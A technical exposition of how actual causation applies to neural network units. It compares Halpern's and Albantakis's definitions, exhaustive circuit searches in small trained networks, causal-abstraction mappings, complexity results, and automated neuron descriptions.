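| Inputs held on | Chance of firing | Ratio (bits) | Effect beyond the parts (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5/16 | 0 | – |
| One | ½ | 0.678 | 0.678 |
| Two | ¾ | 1.263 | 0.585 |
| Three | 1 | 1.678 | 0.415 |
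| Four | 1 | 1.678 | 0 |

With inputs 1110, the actual cause is {A, B, C}, at 1.678 bits. D = 0 lowers the chance of firing from 5/16 to 1/8, so it does not count as having an effect or as part of the cause. With inputs 1111, each of the four triples reaches 1.678 bits and the full set of four inputs does no better, so the cause is one of the triples, but which one is undetermined.

Albantakis and colleagues prove that this holds for any unit with equal weights. If the unit fires, the actual cause of the firing is a set of exactly k inputs, all on. Every set of k or fewer inputs that are all on has the firing as its effect, and no other set has an effect. The formula for causal strength printed with the proof omits binomial coefficients that are in the proof's definition of the sum. With them restored, the formula gives 1.678 bits for this unit, which matches the table.

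Because the cause guarantees the firing, its strength is simply log₂(1/p), where p is the chance that the unit fires on random inputs. Strength therefore measures how rare firing is. A unit with 1,000 inputs and a threshold of 500 fires on about 51 per cent of input patterns, so its 500-member cause has a strength of only 0.96 bits, less than half that of the two-member cause in an AND gate. A single active input on its own has an effect of about 0.035 bits. None of these values depends on how many inputs were on beyond the 500 required, whereas responsibility depends only on that surplus and not on how rare firing is.

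### The silent unit

The causes of a unit's silence follow from the same derivation, with on and off exchanged. The unit is silent if at most k − 1 of its n inputs are on, that is, if at least n − k + 1 are off. The smallest set of inputs that guarantees silence therefore has n − k + 1 members, all off.

In the preprint of their paper, Albantakis and colleagues remark that a silent unit behaves like a firing one with a threshold of n − k. The correct threshold appears to be n − k + 1. A two-input AND gate has n = k = 2, so their formula gives zero, but at least one input must be off for the gate to be silent. For a two-input OR gate the formula gives one, but both inputs must be off. Their second theorem, on gates that combine several ANDs with an OR, agrees with n − k + 1. Under this theorem, the cause of a 0 contains one inactive input from each AND, which is one input for a plain AND gate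 and all of them for a plain OR gate.

The four-input unit is certain to be silent when any two of its inputs are off. When A and B are on and C and D are off (1100), the cause of its silence is {C, D}. The unit is silent for 11 of the 16 input patterns, so the strength of this cause is log₂(16/11), or 0.541 bits. When only A is on (1000), any two of B, C and D are enough to guarantee silence, so the cause is one of these pairs, but which one is undetermined.

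An inactive unit with threshold k and s active inputs needs k − s more active inputs to fire, so each inactive input has responsibility 1/(k − s) for the unit not firing. With a threshold of 3, this responsibility is 1 for inputs 1100, ½ for 1000 and ⅓ for 0000. A unit with 1,000 inputs, a threshold of 500 and 400 active inputs needs 100 more to fire, so each of its 600 inactive inputs has responsibility 1/100.

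### Pairs or triples

For inputs 1111, the causes differ in size between the two approaches. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, each of the six pairs of inputs is a cause of the unit's firing, since switching off any two inputs stops it from firing and switching off one does not. Under the account of Albantakis and colleagues, there is a single cause, a set of three inputs, but it is undetermined which three.

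The two accounts differ because Halpern's definition is based on what would have silenced the unit, while the other is based on what the firing specifies about the inputs. Only five of the 16 input patterns make the unit fire. Two of those five have A, B and C all on, so the firing raises the chance of that combination from ⅛ to ⅖, a factor of 3.2. It raises the chance that A and B are both on from ¼ to ⅗, a factor of only 2.4. The second account therefore selects the triple over the pair.

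This also explains why Albantakis and colleagues complain that Halpern's definition reverses the logic of the gates. When both inputs are on, Halpern's definition gives two separate causes for AND, which needs both inputs, and one joint cause for OR, which needs only one. Their own account gives a joint cause for AND and a single input for OR. But Halpern's answers are correct if the question is which inputs would have to change to turn the gate off, because changing either input turns off an AND gate, while an OR gate turns off only if both change.

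Under Halpern's definition, the causes of an election result get larger as the margin grows. With 11 voters, each supporter of the winner is a cause alone at 6–5. At 8–3 the causes are all the sets of three supporters, at 10–1 all the sets of five, and at 11–0 all the sets of six. Albantakis and colleagues find this odd, since winning takes six votes whatever the count, and in their own account the cause is always a set of six. They also object that at 11–0 each voter would belong to 252 causes, which they consider more than necessary. But someone who wants to overturn the result needs to know the margin, which can't be worked out from a cause that always contains six voters.

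The rule of one cause per event also has a drawback. With inputs 1111, the cause is a triple that omits one input, even though that input did exactly what the other three did. The separate list of effects partly makes up for this, because it includes all four inputs, with 0.678 bits each. But an experimenter who asks for the cause of the firing learns only that it was three of the four inputs.

For units with equal positive weights, either answer, if complete, is enough to work out the other. Turning off a set of active inputs silences the unit exactly when the set includes at least one member of every sufficient set. Any pair includes a member of every triple, but A alone is not in {B, C, D}. A researcher who wants to suppress the unit needs the pairs, and one who wants to infer something from its firing needs the triples.

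### Which inputs to treat as background

Averaging applies only to the inputs treated as variables. Other inputs can be held fixed at their actual values as background conditions, and the choice of which inputs to fix can change the answer.

In an XNOR gate with both inputs A and B on, A has no effect by itself if B is treated as a variable. If B is fixed at 1 as background, the output copies A, so turning A on raises the chance of output 1 from ½ to 1. A is then the cause of the output, with a strength of 1 bit, although nothing about the gate or its inputs has changed.

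Threshold units show the same sensitivity. In the four-input unit with inputs 1110, fixing D at 0 means the unit needs all three remaining inputs to fire. The cause remains {A, B, C}, but its strength rises from 1.678 to 3 bits. Albantakis and colleagues compare this to a vote in which everyone knows that D always votes no, so the other three votes matter more. With inputs 1111, fixing D at 1 means the unit needs only two of the other three inputs. The cause then changes in size, becoming an undetermined pair from A, B and C.

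Albantakis and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that a full description of a mechanism must cover what it does for all possible inputs. Fixing an input at one value largely ignores it. For example, with B fixed at 1, an XNOR gate and an AND gate both copy A, so fixing B this way can't distinguish them, even though an XNOR gate compares its inputs. They also defend giving every combination of inputs equal weight. Suppose A is usually on and B is rarely on. When both are on, both inputs affect an OR gate in the same way, so the causes shouldn't depend on how often each input is on.

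Halpern's reason for his 2015 definition counts against averaging. He allowed only actual values because people appeal to what actually happened when they argue that Suzy's rock and not Billy's broke the bottle. The older versions departed from this by using a single imagined value for each of the other variables, and averaging departs further by using every value they might have had.

When both inputs to an XNOR, A and B, are on, the output is 1. If A had been off and B still on, the output would have been 0. A therefore passes the but-for test, which nearly everyone accepts as enough for causation. An account on which A alone had no effect must either reject that principle or hold that being part of the joint cause satisfies it. No single threshold unit can compute XNOR, so this conflict arises only for groups of units. In a single unit with equal positive weights, turning an input on always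 raises the chance of firing.

The two-gun case, where death = (A and B) or C, raises the opposite problem when A loads one gun, B does not shoot it and C shoots the other. Averaging gives A's loading a positive effect on the death, because the chance of death is ⅝ with A, B and C all left open and ¾ given that A loaded. This effect is 0.263 bits, even though nobody fired the gun A loaded. C is still the only cause, at 0.678 bits. Fixing B's not shooting as background removes A's effect, but the sensible answer then depends on choosing the right background, and Albantakis and colleagues deliberately leave aside questions about the choice of model.

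Some combinations of inputs may never occur in a trained network. For example, if two units copy the same input, an XNOR gate that takes them as inputs always outputs 1. Averaging still gives half the weight to patterns in which the two units differ. The calculation is well defined because an experimenter could produce those patterns by intervening, but it describes what the gate could do rather than what it does in that network.

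The method also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the unit's output for every combination of inputs, including ones that nobody has observed. With 30 on/off inputs, there are already over a billion combinations. *Actual Causation*, a page by the Center for Sleep and Consciousness, has an interactive demonstration on a small network trained on the Iris data set. The demonstration treats each intermediate activation as 1 if it is above zero and 0 otherwise. According to the page, the full analysis has so far worked only for rather small networks.

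### A graded unit and absent inhibition

Reducing an activation to 0 or 1 discards how strongly the unit fired. The account of Albantakis and colleagues doesn't strictly require this, since it allows any finite number of values. In one example, a major and a sergeant can each order a corporal to shoot, order him to halt, or do nothing, and the major's orders take priority. Both order him to shoot, and he does. He would shoot in four of the nine possible combinations, including all three in which the major orders it, so the major's order is the sole cause, with a strength of log₂(9/4) = 1.17 bits. A ReLU's output, however, has no upper limit, and it's impossible to give equal weight to every value in an unbounded range. Applying the account to a ReLU therefore requires choosing a limit and dividing the range into steps.

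Counterfactual tests don't need this averaging. To illustrate them, we can use a ReLU unit with a bias of −2 and three inputs with weights 3, 2 and −4. The first two inputs are 1 and the third is 0, so the weighted sum plus the bias is 3 + 2 + 0 − 2 = 3, and the activation is 3.

| Change | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| First input off | 0 | 0 |
| Second input off | 1 | 1 |
| Third input on | −1 | 0 |

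The first input is a but-for cause of the unit's firing, because the unit would not have fired without it. The third input's being off is also a but-for cause, because the unit would not have fired if that input had been on. The second input is not a cause of the firing, and no change to the other two would make it one. If the inputs can only be on or off, the unit fires exactly when the first is on and the third is off.

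The second input helps explain why the unit fired so strongly, since without it the activation would have been 1 rather than 3. It does not explain why the activation was above zero. If the effect is an activation of exactly 3, all three inputs are but-for causes. A researcher who asks only about exact activations will therefore find more causes than one who asks whether the unit fired, but will not distinguish the input that made the unit fire from the input that only made it fire more strongly.

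A common way to break down a unit's activation is to multiply each input by its weight, which here gives 3, 2 and 0. The third input added nothing to the sum, but the unit fired only because that input was off. This breakdown misses the effect of inhibitory inputs that are off. Finding it requires checking what the unit would have done if they had been on.

The definitions treat such an absence like any other cause. Halpern's test is whether some other value of the variable would have prevented the effect, and it applies equally to actual values of 0 and 1. Albantakis and colleagues state that the labels on a unit's states have no meaning of their own, so causation by absence needs no special rule. If we record this unit only as firing or silent, and its inputs only as on or off, their calculation is the same as for an AND gate. The cause is the first input being on together with the third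 being off, with a causal strength of 2 bits.

Whether the third input's absence caused the unit to fire also depends on what value the input would otherwise have had. At 0.5, it would have lowered the sum only to 1, and the unit would still have fired. It would have prevented the unit from firing only at 0.75 or above. For a graded input, "on" is therefore too indefinite an alternative to settle whether the absence was a cause.

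The bias is a background condition here. If it were −1.9 instead of −2, the unit would still fire without the first input, with an activation of 0.1. Either of the first two inputs would then be enough, as long as the third stayed off, and the first input's responsibility for the firing would drop from 1 to ½. A small change in one parameter can therefore turn a but-for cause into a redundant one while barely changing the activation.

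The amounts don't add up to the activation either. Switching off the first input lowers the activation by 3, switching off the second lowers it by 2, and switching on the third lowers it by 3, which totals 8 for an activation of 3. The effects of the first two inputs alone add up to 5, although switching both off can lower the activation by at most 3. Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order of adding the inputs, are one way to divide a total without counting any of it twice.

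Counting absences as causes can produce very long lists. If the unit had 1,000 inhibitory inputs like the third, all off, the absence of each would be a but-for cause with responsibility 1. The smallest sufficient set would then have 1,001 members, made up of those absences and the first input. Every inhibitory input to McCulloch and Pitts's original cell worked this way, since any one of them could stop the cell from firing. Comparing two particular inputs to the network can shorten the list. If the unit fires on one photograph and not on another, the inhibitors worth naming are those that were off for the first and on for the second.

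## Exhaustive searches of small trained networks

In the examples so far, someone chose the weights to illustrate a point. In a real network, training sets the weights, and nobody knows beforehand which logic gates, if any, the units compute. Researchers usually propose one explanation and test whether it fits. In a large network, a good fit doesn't rule out other explanations, and failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor. But in a network with a handful of units, a computer can test every candidate explanation of a given form, so a finding that several fit perfectly, or that none does, can't be the result of an incomplete search.

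Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) ran an exhaustive search in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained small networks on logic gates and asked whether each network's behaviour had a single explanation under the field's existing criteria. Their main example computes XOR and has two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) of three units each. They define an explanation as an algorithm together with the part of the network that carries it out. A researcher can look for either one first.

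### Finding a circuit and then interpreting it

The "where-then-what" strategy first finds a circuit that can do the task alone, then works out what its units compute. Circuit error is the share of inputs for which the circuit, with everything outside it switched off, gives a different output from the full network. A perfect circuit has an error of zero.

A hand-built XOR network of three threshold units shows how this works:

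- H₁ fires if A + B is at least 1, so it computes OR.
- H₂ fires if A + B is at least 2, so it computes AND.
- Y, the output, fires if H₁ − H₂ is at least 1.

Only the circuit with both hidden units has zero error. Switching off H₂ makes Y copy H₁, which is wrong only when both inputs are on, so the circuit error is ¼. If H₁ is switched off instead, Y never fires and the error is ½.

If the network also has H₃, a duplicate of H₁, and Y fires when H₁ + H₃ − 2H₂ is at least 1, there are three perfect circuits, because H₂ can work with H₁, with H₃ or with both. With ten copies of the OR unit and the weight on H₂ raised to match, there would be 1,023. Only ten of those would be minimal, meaning they contain no smaller perfect circuit.

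Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in the trained XOR network. The network's six hidden units form only 64 subsets, so some circuits must contain the same units but differ in their connections. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 logic-gate interpretations, which makes about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

A few units can have hundreds of interpretations partly because a unit seldom receives every possible combination of inputs. In the first hand-built network, H₂ is never on while H₁ is off, so the output unit could be computing "H₁ and not H₂" or "H₁ XOR H₂", which differ only in that case. More combinations are missing in the second hidden layer of the trained network. A unit there has three inputs, so if each is either on or off, its truth table has eight rows. The network has only four possible inputs, so at least four of those rows never occur, and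 there are 16 ways to fill in four missing rows.

An experimenter can fill in the missing rows by intervening. Setting H₁ to 0 and H₂ to 1 leaves Y off, which rules out XOR. But as with the XNOR gate whose two inputs always match, the intervention shows what the unit could do rather than what it does in the network.

The logical function a graded unit computes also depends on which activations count as on. A ReLU unit that computes max(0, A + B) has activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four input patterns. It computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as on, and AND if the cut-off is 1.5. Swapping the labels "on" and "off" for an internal unit turns AND into NAND.

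The rest of the circuit can rule out some labels. Suppose this unit is U, a second unit is V = max(0, A + B − 1), and the output is U − 2V, which again gives XOR. V is above zero only when both inputs are on, so it computes AND. If U also computed AND, both units would be off for inputs 0, 0 and for inputs 1, 0. No gate that takes U and V as inputs could then output 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second, as XOR requires. Calling U an OR gate avoids this problem.

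### Starting from an algorithm

The opposite strategy, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm and looks for units that could carry out its steps. It relies on causal abstraction, in which a simpler causal model stands in for the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal version that goes back to Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. Each variable in the algorithm is assigned a separate set of units, though some units may be left unassigned. A function translates the activations of each set into the value of its variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if interventions on the variables have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the units.

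Researchers usually use interchange interventions to test whether units in a network correspond to a variable in an algorithm. They run the network on one input, the base, but use activation patching to give those units the activations they have on another input, the source. They make the same change to the matching variable in the algorithm, and the algorithm's output is the prediction for the network's output. Interchange accuracy is the proportion of tests in which the two outputs agree.

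One candidate algorithm for the first hand-built network is "P = A or B; Q = A and B; output P and not Q", with P matched to H₁. For base 1, 0 and source 0, 0, it correctly predicts that the output will change from 1 to 0. It is right for all 16 pairs of base and source, so its interchange accuracy is 100 per cent. A rival algorithm that outputs "P XOR Q" gives the right answer for every ordinary input but fails the interchange test with base 1, 1 and source 0, 0, so its accuracy is 15 out of 16, or about 94 per cent.

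When P is matched to H₁ alone, the duplicate unit H₃ reduces the accuracy to 14 out of 16. For example, the base 1, 0 and the source 0, 0 should give an output of 0, but H₃ is still on and keeps the output at 1. Matching P to H₁ and H₃ together restores the accuracy to 100 per cent. The two criteria therefore give different results for H₁, which belongs to a perfect circuit that leaves H₃ out but does not carry the variable "A or B" by itself.

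More than one explanation can pass this more demanding test. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms for XOR and found 159 mappings that were both perfect and minimal, so at least one of the algorithms must fit the same small network in 80 or more ways. Circuits with superfluous parts can inflate a raw count of perfect circuits, but these mappings have no such parts.

The counts grew with the size of the network. They fell when one network had to learn several gates together, perhaps because it had less spare capacity for redundant routes. In a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the researchers could search only the last layers exhaustively, and they found 3,209 valid circuits there.

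### What it means to say "this unit computes AND"

The claim that a unit computes AND is an interpretation of its weights and activations. It depends on the cut-off between on and off, which inputs count, and which circuit the unit is assumed to belong to. When tens of thousands of combinations of these choices fit perfectly, a unit may be an AND gate in one combination and something else, or absent from the circuit, in another.

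Finding one perfect explanation therefore shows that the network can be described that way. To claim that the network works in that way and no other, a researcher would have to rule out the rival explanations or show that they agree about the unit. In the hand-built network with the duplicate, for example, every perfect circuit includes H₂, while H₁ and H₃ can each be left out. The claim "H₂ computes AND, and the network needs it" is therefore much safer than the corresponding claim about H₁.

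Méloux and colleagues consider the response that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. This works well for prediction, since every perfect circuit gives the right output for the inputs it covers, but less well for control. Someone who knows only the circuit of H₁ and H₂ would expect switching off H₁ to stop the output for inputs 1, 0, but H₃ then produces it instead. Two explanations can predict the same outputs but lead an engineer to make different changes, so an engineer who wants to alter the network needs an explanation that has also passed tests of the intended alteration.

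Another response is to set stricter criteria for explanations. Minimality rules out circuits with unnecessary components, and interchange interventions rule out algorithms that merely produce the right outputs. Requiring an explanation to meet several criteria at once would leave fewer candidates, but the 159 mappings had already met two demanding criteria. Any further criterion would need a better justification than that it leaves only one explanation.

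Another fair objection is that toy networks may be misleading. A network for XOR has only four possible inputs, so many explanations will fit by chance. The counts fell in networks that learned several gates, which supports this objection because large networks learn many things at once. But the counts grew with network size, and the digit classifier had 3,209 circuits, which is evidence against the objection. Nobody can list every explanation of a large language model, so it is unknown whether the effect of size or of learning many things is stronger at that scale.

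### Mappings that can fit anything

Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations of particular networks, while Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result about what happens when the mapping between network and algorithm can take any form. Many researchers doubt that single units are the right places to look for an algorithm's variables, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. They therefore transform a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between two inputs, and transform the result back. The transformation must be reversible so that no information is lost. If it leaves the activations unchanged, the method tests single units. With a linear transformation, the method tests directions, which are weighted mixtures of units, and with a non-linear one it can test almost any pattern.

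Sutter and colleagues proved that without a limit on the transformation, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
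- The network performs the task correctly.

The argument relies heavily on the second assumption. If every input produces a distinct pattern in a layer, the pattern identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated transformation can then act as a lookup table that converts each pattern into whatever variable the algorithm requires. By the third assumption, the table can also convert an altered variable back into activations that produce the required output. Such a fit shows that the layer still contains the information about the input, but it doesn't show how the network uses that information.

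They then tested whether such transformations can be learned in practice. In one task, a network receives four short vectors and must decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. They trained a network with three layers of 16 units until it was almost always right. Mappings to units generally had the lowest interchange accuracy. Linear mappings did well in the earlier layers but much worse in the third, which might suggest that the network had finished comparing the pairs by then. With non-linear mappings, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, and it was above 80 per cent even in a network with random weights. The exception was an algorithm that copies the first vector, for which accuracy stayed near 50 per cent under every mapping. Further tests suggested that the learned transformation was too small to do better.

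The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Each sentence introduces two people, one of whom then gives or says something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet non-linear mappings aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect in models with random weights. These models do not meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the experiments cover cases that the proof does not. The largest model began to master the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex mapping fitted almost perfectly from the start of training.

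These mappings failed on test sentences containing names that had not been used to learn the mapping. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, and it relies on what Sutter and colleagues describe as a form of extreme overfitting. A researcher who finds a mapping should therefore test it on new kinds of input. Comparing the network with an untrained one is also useful, because a mapping that fits random weights can't be evidence of anything the network learned.

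Limiting the mapping to single units or small groups prevents this kind of empty success, because there is no transformation to produce the match, but those mappings fitted worst. Linear mappings came closer to tracking what the largest language model could do, and their accuracy rose with the model's during training. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument for linear mappings. They recommend choosing the limit on the mapping case by case, based on what there is reason to believe about how the network stores information.

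### Why the search does not scale

A fully connected network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output has 18 connections, which form 262,144 subsets. A computer can check them all, but each additional connection doubles the number of subsets. A better method, if one exists, might avoid most of the checking.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied this question for explanations in terms of a network's inputs. In their example, a journal's software rejects a paper and the author demands a reason. The editor could name the smallest change that would have got the paper accepted, which resembles a but-for test. The editor could also name a set of features that guaranteed rejection whatever the rest of the paper was like, which is a sufficient set. A third option is to give the proportion of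 papers with certain features that get accepted, which is close to the averaging that Albantakis and colleagues use.

The table compares a single threshold unit with a multilayer network of ReLU units. In both, every input is on or off and the output is yes or no. "Easy" means the running time grows only as a power of the network's size.

| Question | One threshold unit | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|
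| Can changing at most k inputs flip the output? | Easy | NP-complete |
| Is this set of inputs sufficient for the output? | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k inputs? | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many settings of the remaining inputs give "yes"? | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check. For example, one can flip a suggested set of inputs and see whether the output changes, but there may be too many sets to try them all. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is easy to check. One setting of the other inputs that changes the output proves that a set is not sufficient, but proving that it is sufficient may require ruling out every setting. Finding a small sufficient set is harder still to check by brute force, because one has to search through the sets and each is hard to verify. Problems with this nested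 form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions, which can be hard even when finding one solution is easy.

Most of this searching is unnecessary for a single unit, because its inputs add up. Take a unit with weights 5, 4, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 6, with all four inputs on, for a total of 12. Switching off the largest inputs first is the quickest way to stop it firing. The total falls to 7 and then to 3, so two changes are enough. The two largest inputs also form a smallest sufficient set, since 5 + 4 exceeds 6. There is no such shortcut for counting the input patterns that make the unit fire when the weights differ. The causal strength that Albantakis and colleagues assign to a firing requires this count. It has a simple formula when all the weights are equal, but trained weights almost never are.

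The difference between the two columns also applies to units inside a network. A unit in the first hidden layer acts directly on the input as a single unit, so it is easy to find the smallest input change that would have silenced it. A unit in a later layer is the output of a smaller multilayer network, so finding that change requires analyzing the smaller network. The problem becomes easy again if we consider changes to the activations in the layer just before the unit instead of changes to the input, but this explains the unit in terms of other hidden units whose own activations remain unexplained.

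Barceló and colleagues also used a finer analysis to show that some of these questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. They do not claim that computing time is the right measure of how interpretable a model is. Their results concern the worst case, so a particular trained network might be much easier to explain.

Searching for circuits of hidden units is no easier. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed problems such as finding a circuit, with at most a given number of units, that by itself gives a network's output on one input. Many versions of this problem are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, and restricting them to shallow networks does not remove the difficulty. Many of the circuit problems they considered are also intractable to approximate in general.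 They justify analysing worst cases by arguing that too little is known about typical ones.

Adolfi and colleagues distinguish local circuits, which must match the network on a known set of inputs, from global circuits, which must match it on every input. In the hand-built network with a duplicate, H₃ alone is a perfect local circuit for the inputs 1, 0, because it is enough to turn on the output. It is wrong for the inputs 1, 1, because without H₂ the output stays on. The researchers use the difference between local and global problems to help explain why circuits that look faithful in experiments may fail elsewhere.

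A more modest, achievable goal is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one unit known to be a breaking point, meaning that the circuit fails without it. It may also contain units that do nothing useful. For a single input, one can find such a circuit by putting the units in any order and removing them one by one from the front. If the empty network fails, as it usually does, one of the removals must have broken the behaviour. Binary search finds such a removal in about ten tests for 1,000 units. The result depends on the order, however. With inputs 1, 0 in the hand-built network, removing H₂, H₁ and H₃ in turn makes H₃ the breaking point, while removing H₂, H₃ and H₁ makes it H₁.

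Adolfi and colleagues also define necessary circuits, which consist of the units shared by every minimal sufficient circuit, such as H₂ in the example. Researchers are still looking for efficient ways to find circuits, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks methods with provable guarantees.

### Algorithms that compute exact causes

Computing degrees of responsibility is hard in general, but Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues give a fast method for logical formulae in which each variable occurs only once. It computes every input's degree of responsibility in time proportional to the length of the formula. For "(A or B) and C" with all three inputs on, the method first works up from the inputs, counting the fewest input changes that would flip each gate. Turning off the OR gate takes two changes, and turning off the whole formula takes one, because switching off C is enough. The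 method then works back down, counting how many other inputs must change before each input becomes critical. C is already critical, so its responsibility is 1. A becomes critical only when B is off, and B only when A is off, so each has a responsibility of ½.

The method requires a formula that branches like a tree. Even the hand-built XOR network breaks this condition, because A and B each feed both H₁ and H₂. In a trained network, almost every unit feeds many others. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues had to use brute force for formulae that repeat a variable.

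Strobel and colleagues' preprint of August 2026 covers a wider range of cases. They apply Halpern's 2015 definition to a causal model of how the input features affect one another. In each test, a feature is either changed as part of the candidate cause, held at its actual value, or left to follow its equation. With 28 features, there are 3²⁸, or about 2.3 × 10¹³, ways to assign these roles.

The method, called branch and bound, tests a group of assignments at once by leaving some roles undecided. It calculates a range that is sure to contain the network's output for every assignment in the group. If every output in the range gives the original prediction, the method discards the group. If every output in the range gives a different prediction, the method has confirmed a cause. Otherwise it splits the group in two by deciding one more role, and repeats the calculation.

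In one example, a network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, where 0.5 or above counts as high risk. The applicant has high expenses, negative cash flow and high income. Changing the expenses to low, and letting the other features respond, lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Changing only the cash flow leaves the applicant at high risk, because the applicant then takes on unsecured exposure in the model. If the cash flow changes while unsecured exposure is held at its actual value, the score falls below 0.5, so negative cash flow is also a cause. For high income, the first range of scores is 0.08 to 1.00, which is inconclusive because it includes scores on both sides of 0.5. After further splits, the applicant remains at high risk in every case, so high income is not a cause.

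Strobel and colleagues compared the method with three others, using networks with 480 hidden units and a limit of 180 seconds per run:

| Method | Results as the number of features grows |
|---|---|
| Branch and bound | Finished every run up to 28 features, with a median of 34.5 seconds at 28; none at 34 |
| Brute force | Finished every run up to 20, with a median of 92.0 seconds at 20; none at 22 |
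| Heuristic search | Fastest up to 10, with a median below 3 seconds; none at 16 |
| Integer programming | Timed out on most runs at 8 and on all at 10 |

With 20 features, branch and bound took a median of 5.8 seconds, about a sixteenth of the time brute force took. The two methods found identical causes whenever both finished. The heuristic search is faster on small problems but is not guaranteed to find every cause or to return only minimal ones. For 18.3 per cent of the predictions, no cause existed, because no change that the causal model allowed moved the output by more than the required 0.3.

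With ten features, going from 96 to 8,160 hidden units hardly changed the running time, because the method searches over the features and only passes ranges of values through the hidden units. For the same reason, the causes it finds are always features, never hidden units.

The causes found also depend on the causal model of the features. In a case study, a network flagged American households receiving food assistance for a review of possible payment errors. When Strobel and colleagues ignored the dependencies between features, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9 per cent of the reported causes were spurious according to their causal model. They derived that model from the programme's regulations, so that percentage is only as reliable as their reading of the rules.

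For hidden units, the weights supply the causal model, so nobody would have to guess at it. But activations are graded, and the method requires every variable to be on or off. Strobel and colleagues note that with continuous variables one must first specify which alternative values to allow and what counts as a minimal cause. If one reduced the six hidden units of the XOR network to on and off, there would be 3⁶, or 729, ways to assign the three roles for each input. For a layer of 1,000 units, there would be about 10⁴⁷⁷.

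## Observing when a unit fires and tracing what drives it

Large networks have too many units for an exhaustive search, so researchers usually start by running the network on thousands of inputs and recording a unit's activation on each. They then look for what the inputs with the strongest activations have in common, which can suggest possible reasons why the unit activated. To confirm one, they have to change the input or an earlier unit and see whether the activation changes too.

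### Top-activating examples and selectivity

A unit's top-activating examples, the inputs that activate it most, can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran more than 600,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at unit 221 in the last layer. Its top sentences from Quora were questions about what a song meant, those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported events, and those from novels described people taking documents and other objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who used only one collection would have seen a clear pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion about the unit.

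The units that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the collections. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of ten sentences that activated a unit most, but in only 14 per cent of the sets of ten random sentences. For random mixtures of units, however, they agreed on a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets of top sentences. Sentences on similar subjects have similar activations in BERT, so the top sentences for almost any mixture will resemble one another. A pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit has a special role.

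Some units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allowed for this by describing each unit with a logical combination of concepts instead of a single label. They found that many units in an image classifier responded to a coherent concept, while others responded to several unrelated concepts. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, instead calculate how strongly each unit supports various propositions, such as that an image shows the digit 2.

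A unit is selective for something if it activates on that thing and on little else. Two measures of this are precision, which is how often the unit activates on inputs that fit a description, and recall, which is how often the inputs that activate the unit fit that description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates them with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit activates on the dogs and the cat. A third measure divides the number of images that both fit the description and activate the unit by the number that do either.

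| Description | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Checking a description against the top-activating examples measures only recall, so "animal" does as well as "pet".

### Descriptions written by a language model

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work of describing units. They applied their method to all 307,200 units in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the steps:

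1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts. Show GPT-4 the 20 that activated the unit most, with the activation on each token, and ask for a short description.
2. Give GPT-4 the description without the activations, and have it predict the unit's activation on each token of some evaluation texts. This step is called simulation.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the description's score.

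Suppose a unit's activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 0. Predictions of 0, 5, 0 and 0 score a perfect 1, because correlation ignores scale. Predictions of 0, 5, 0 and 5 score 0.58, because the description led the simulator to predict an activation on the fourth token, where the unit was inactive.

Most units activate rarely, so a few random texts might contain no activations. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. Units in layer 10 averaged only 0.147 on this mixture. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models.

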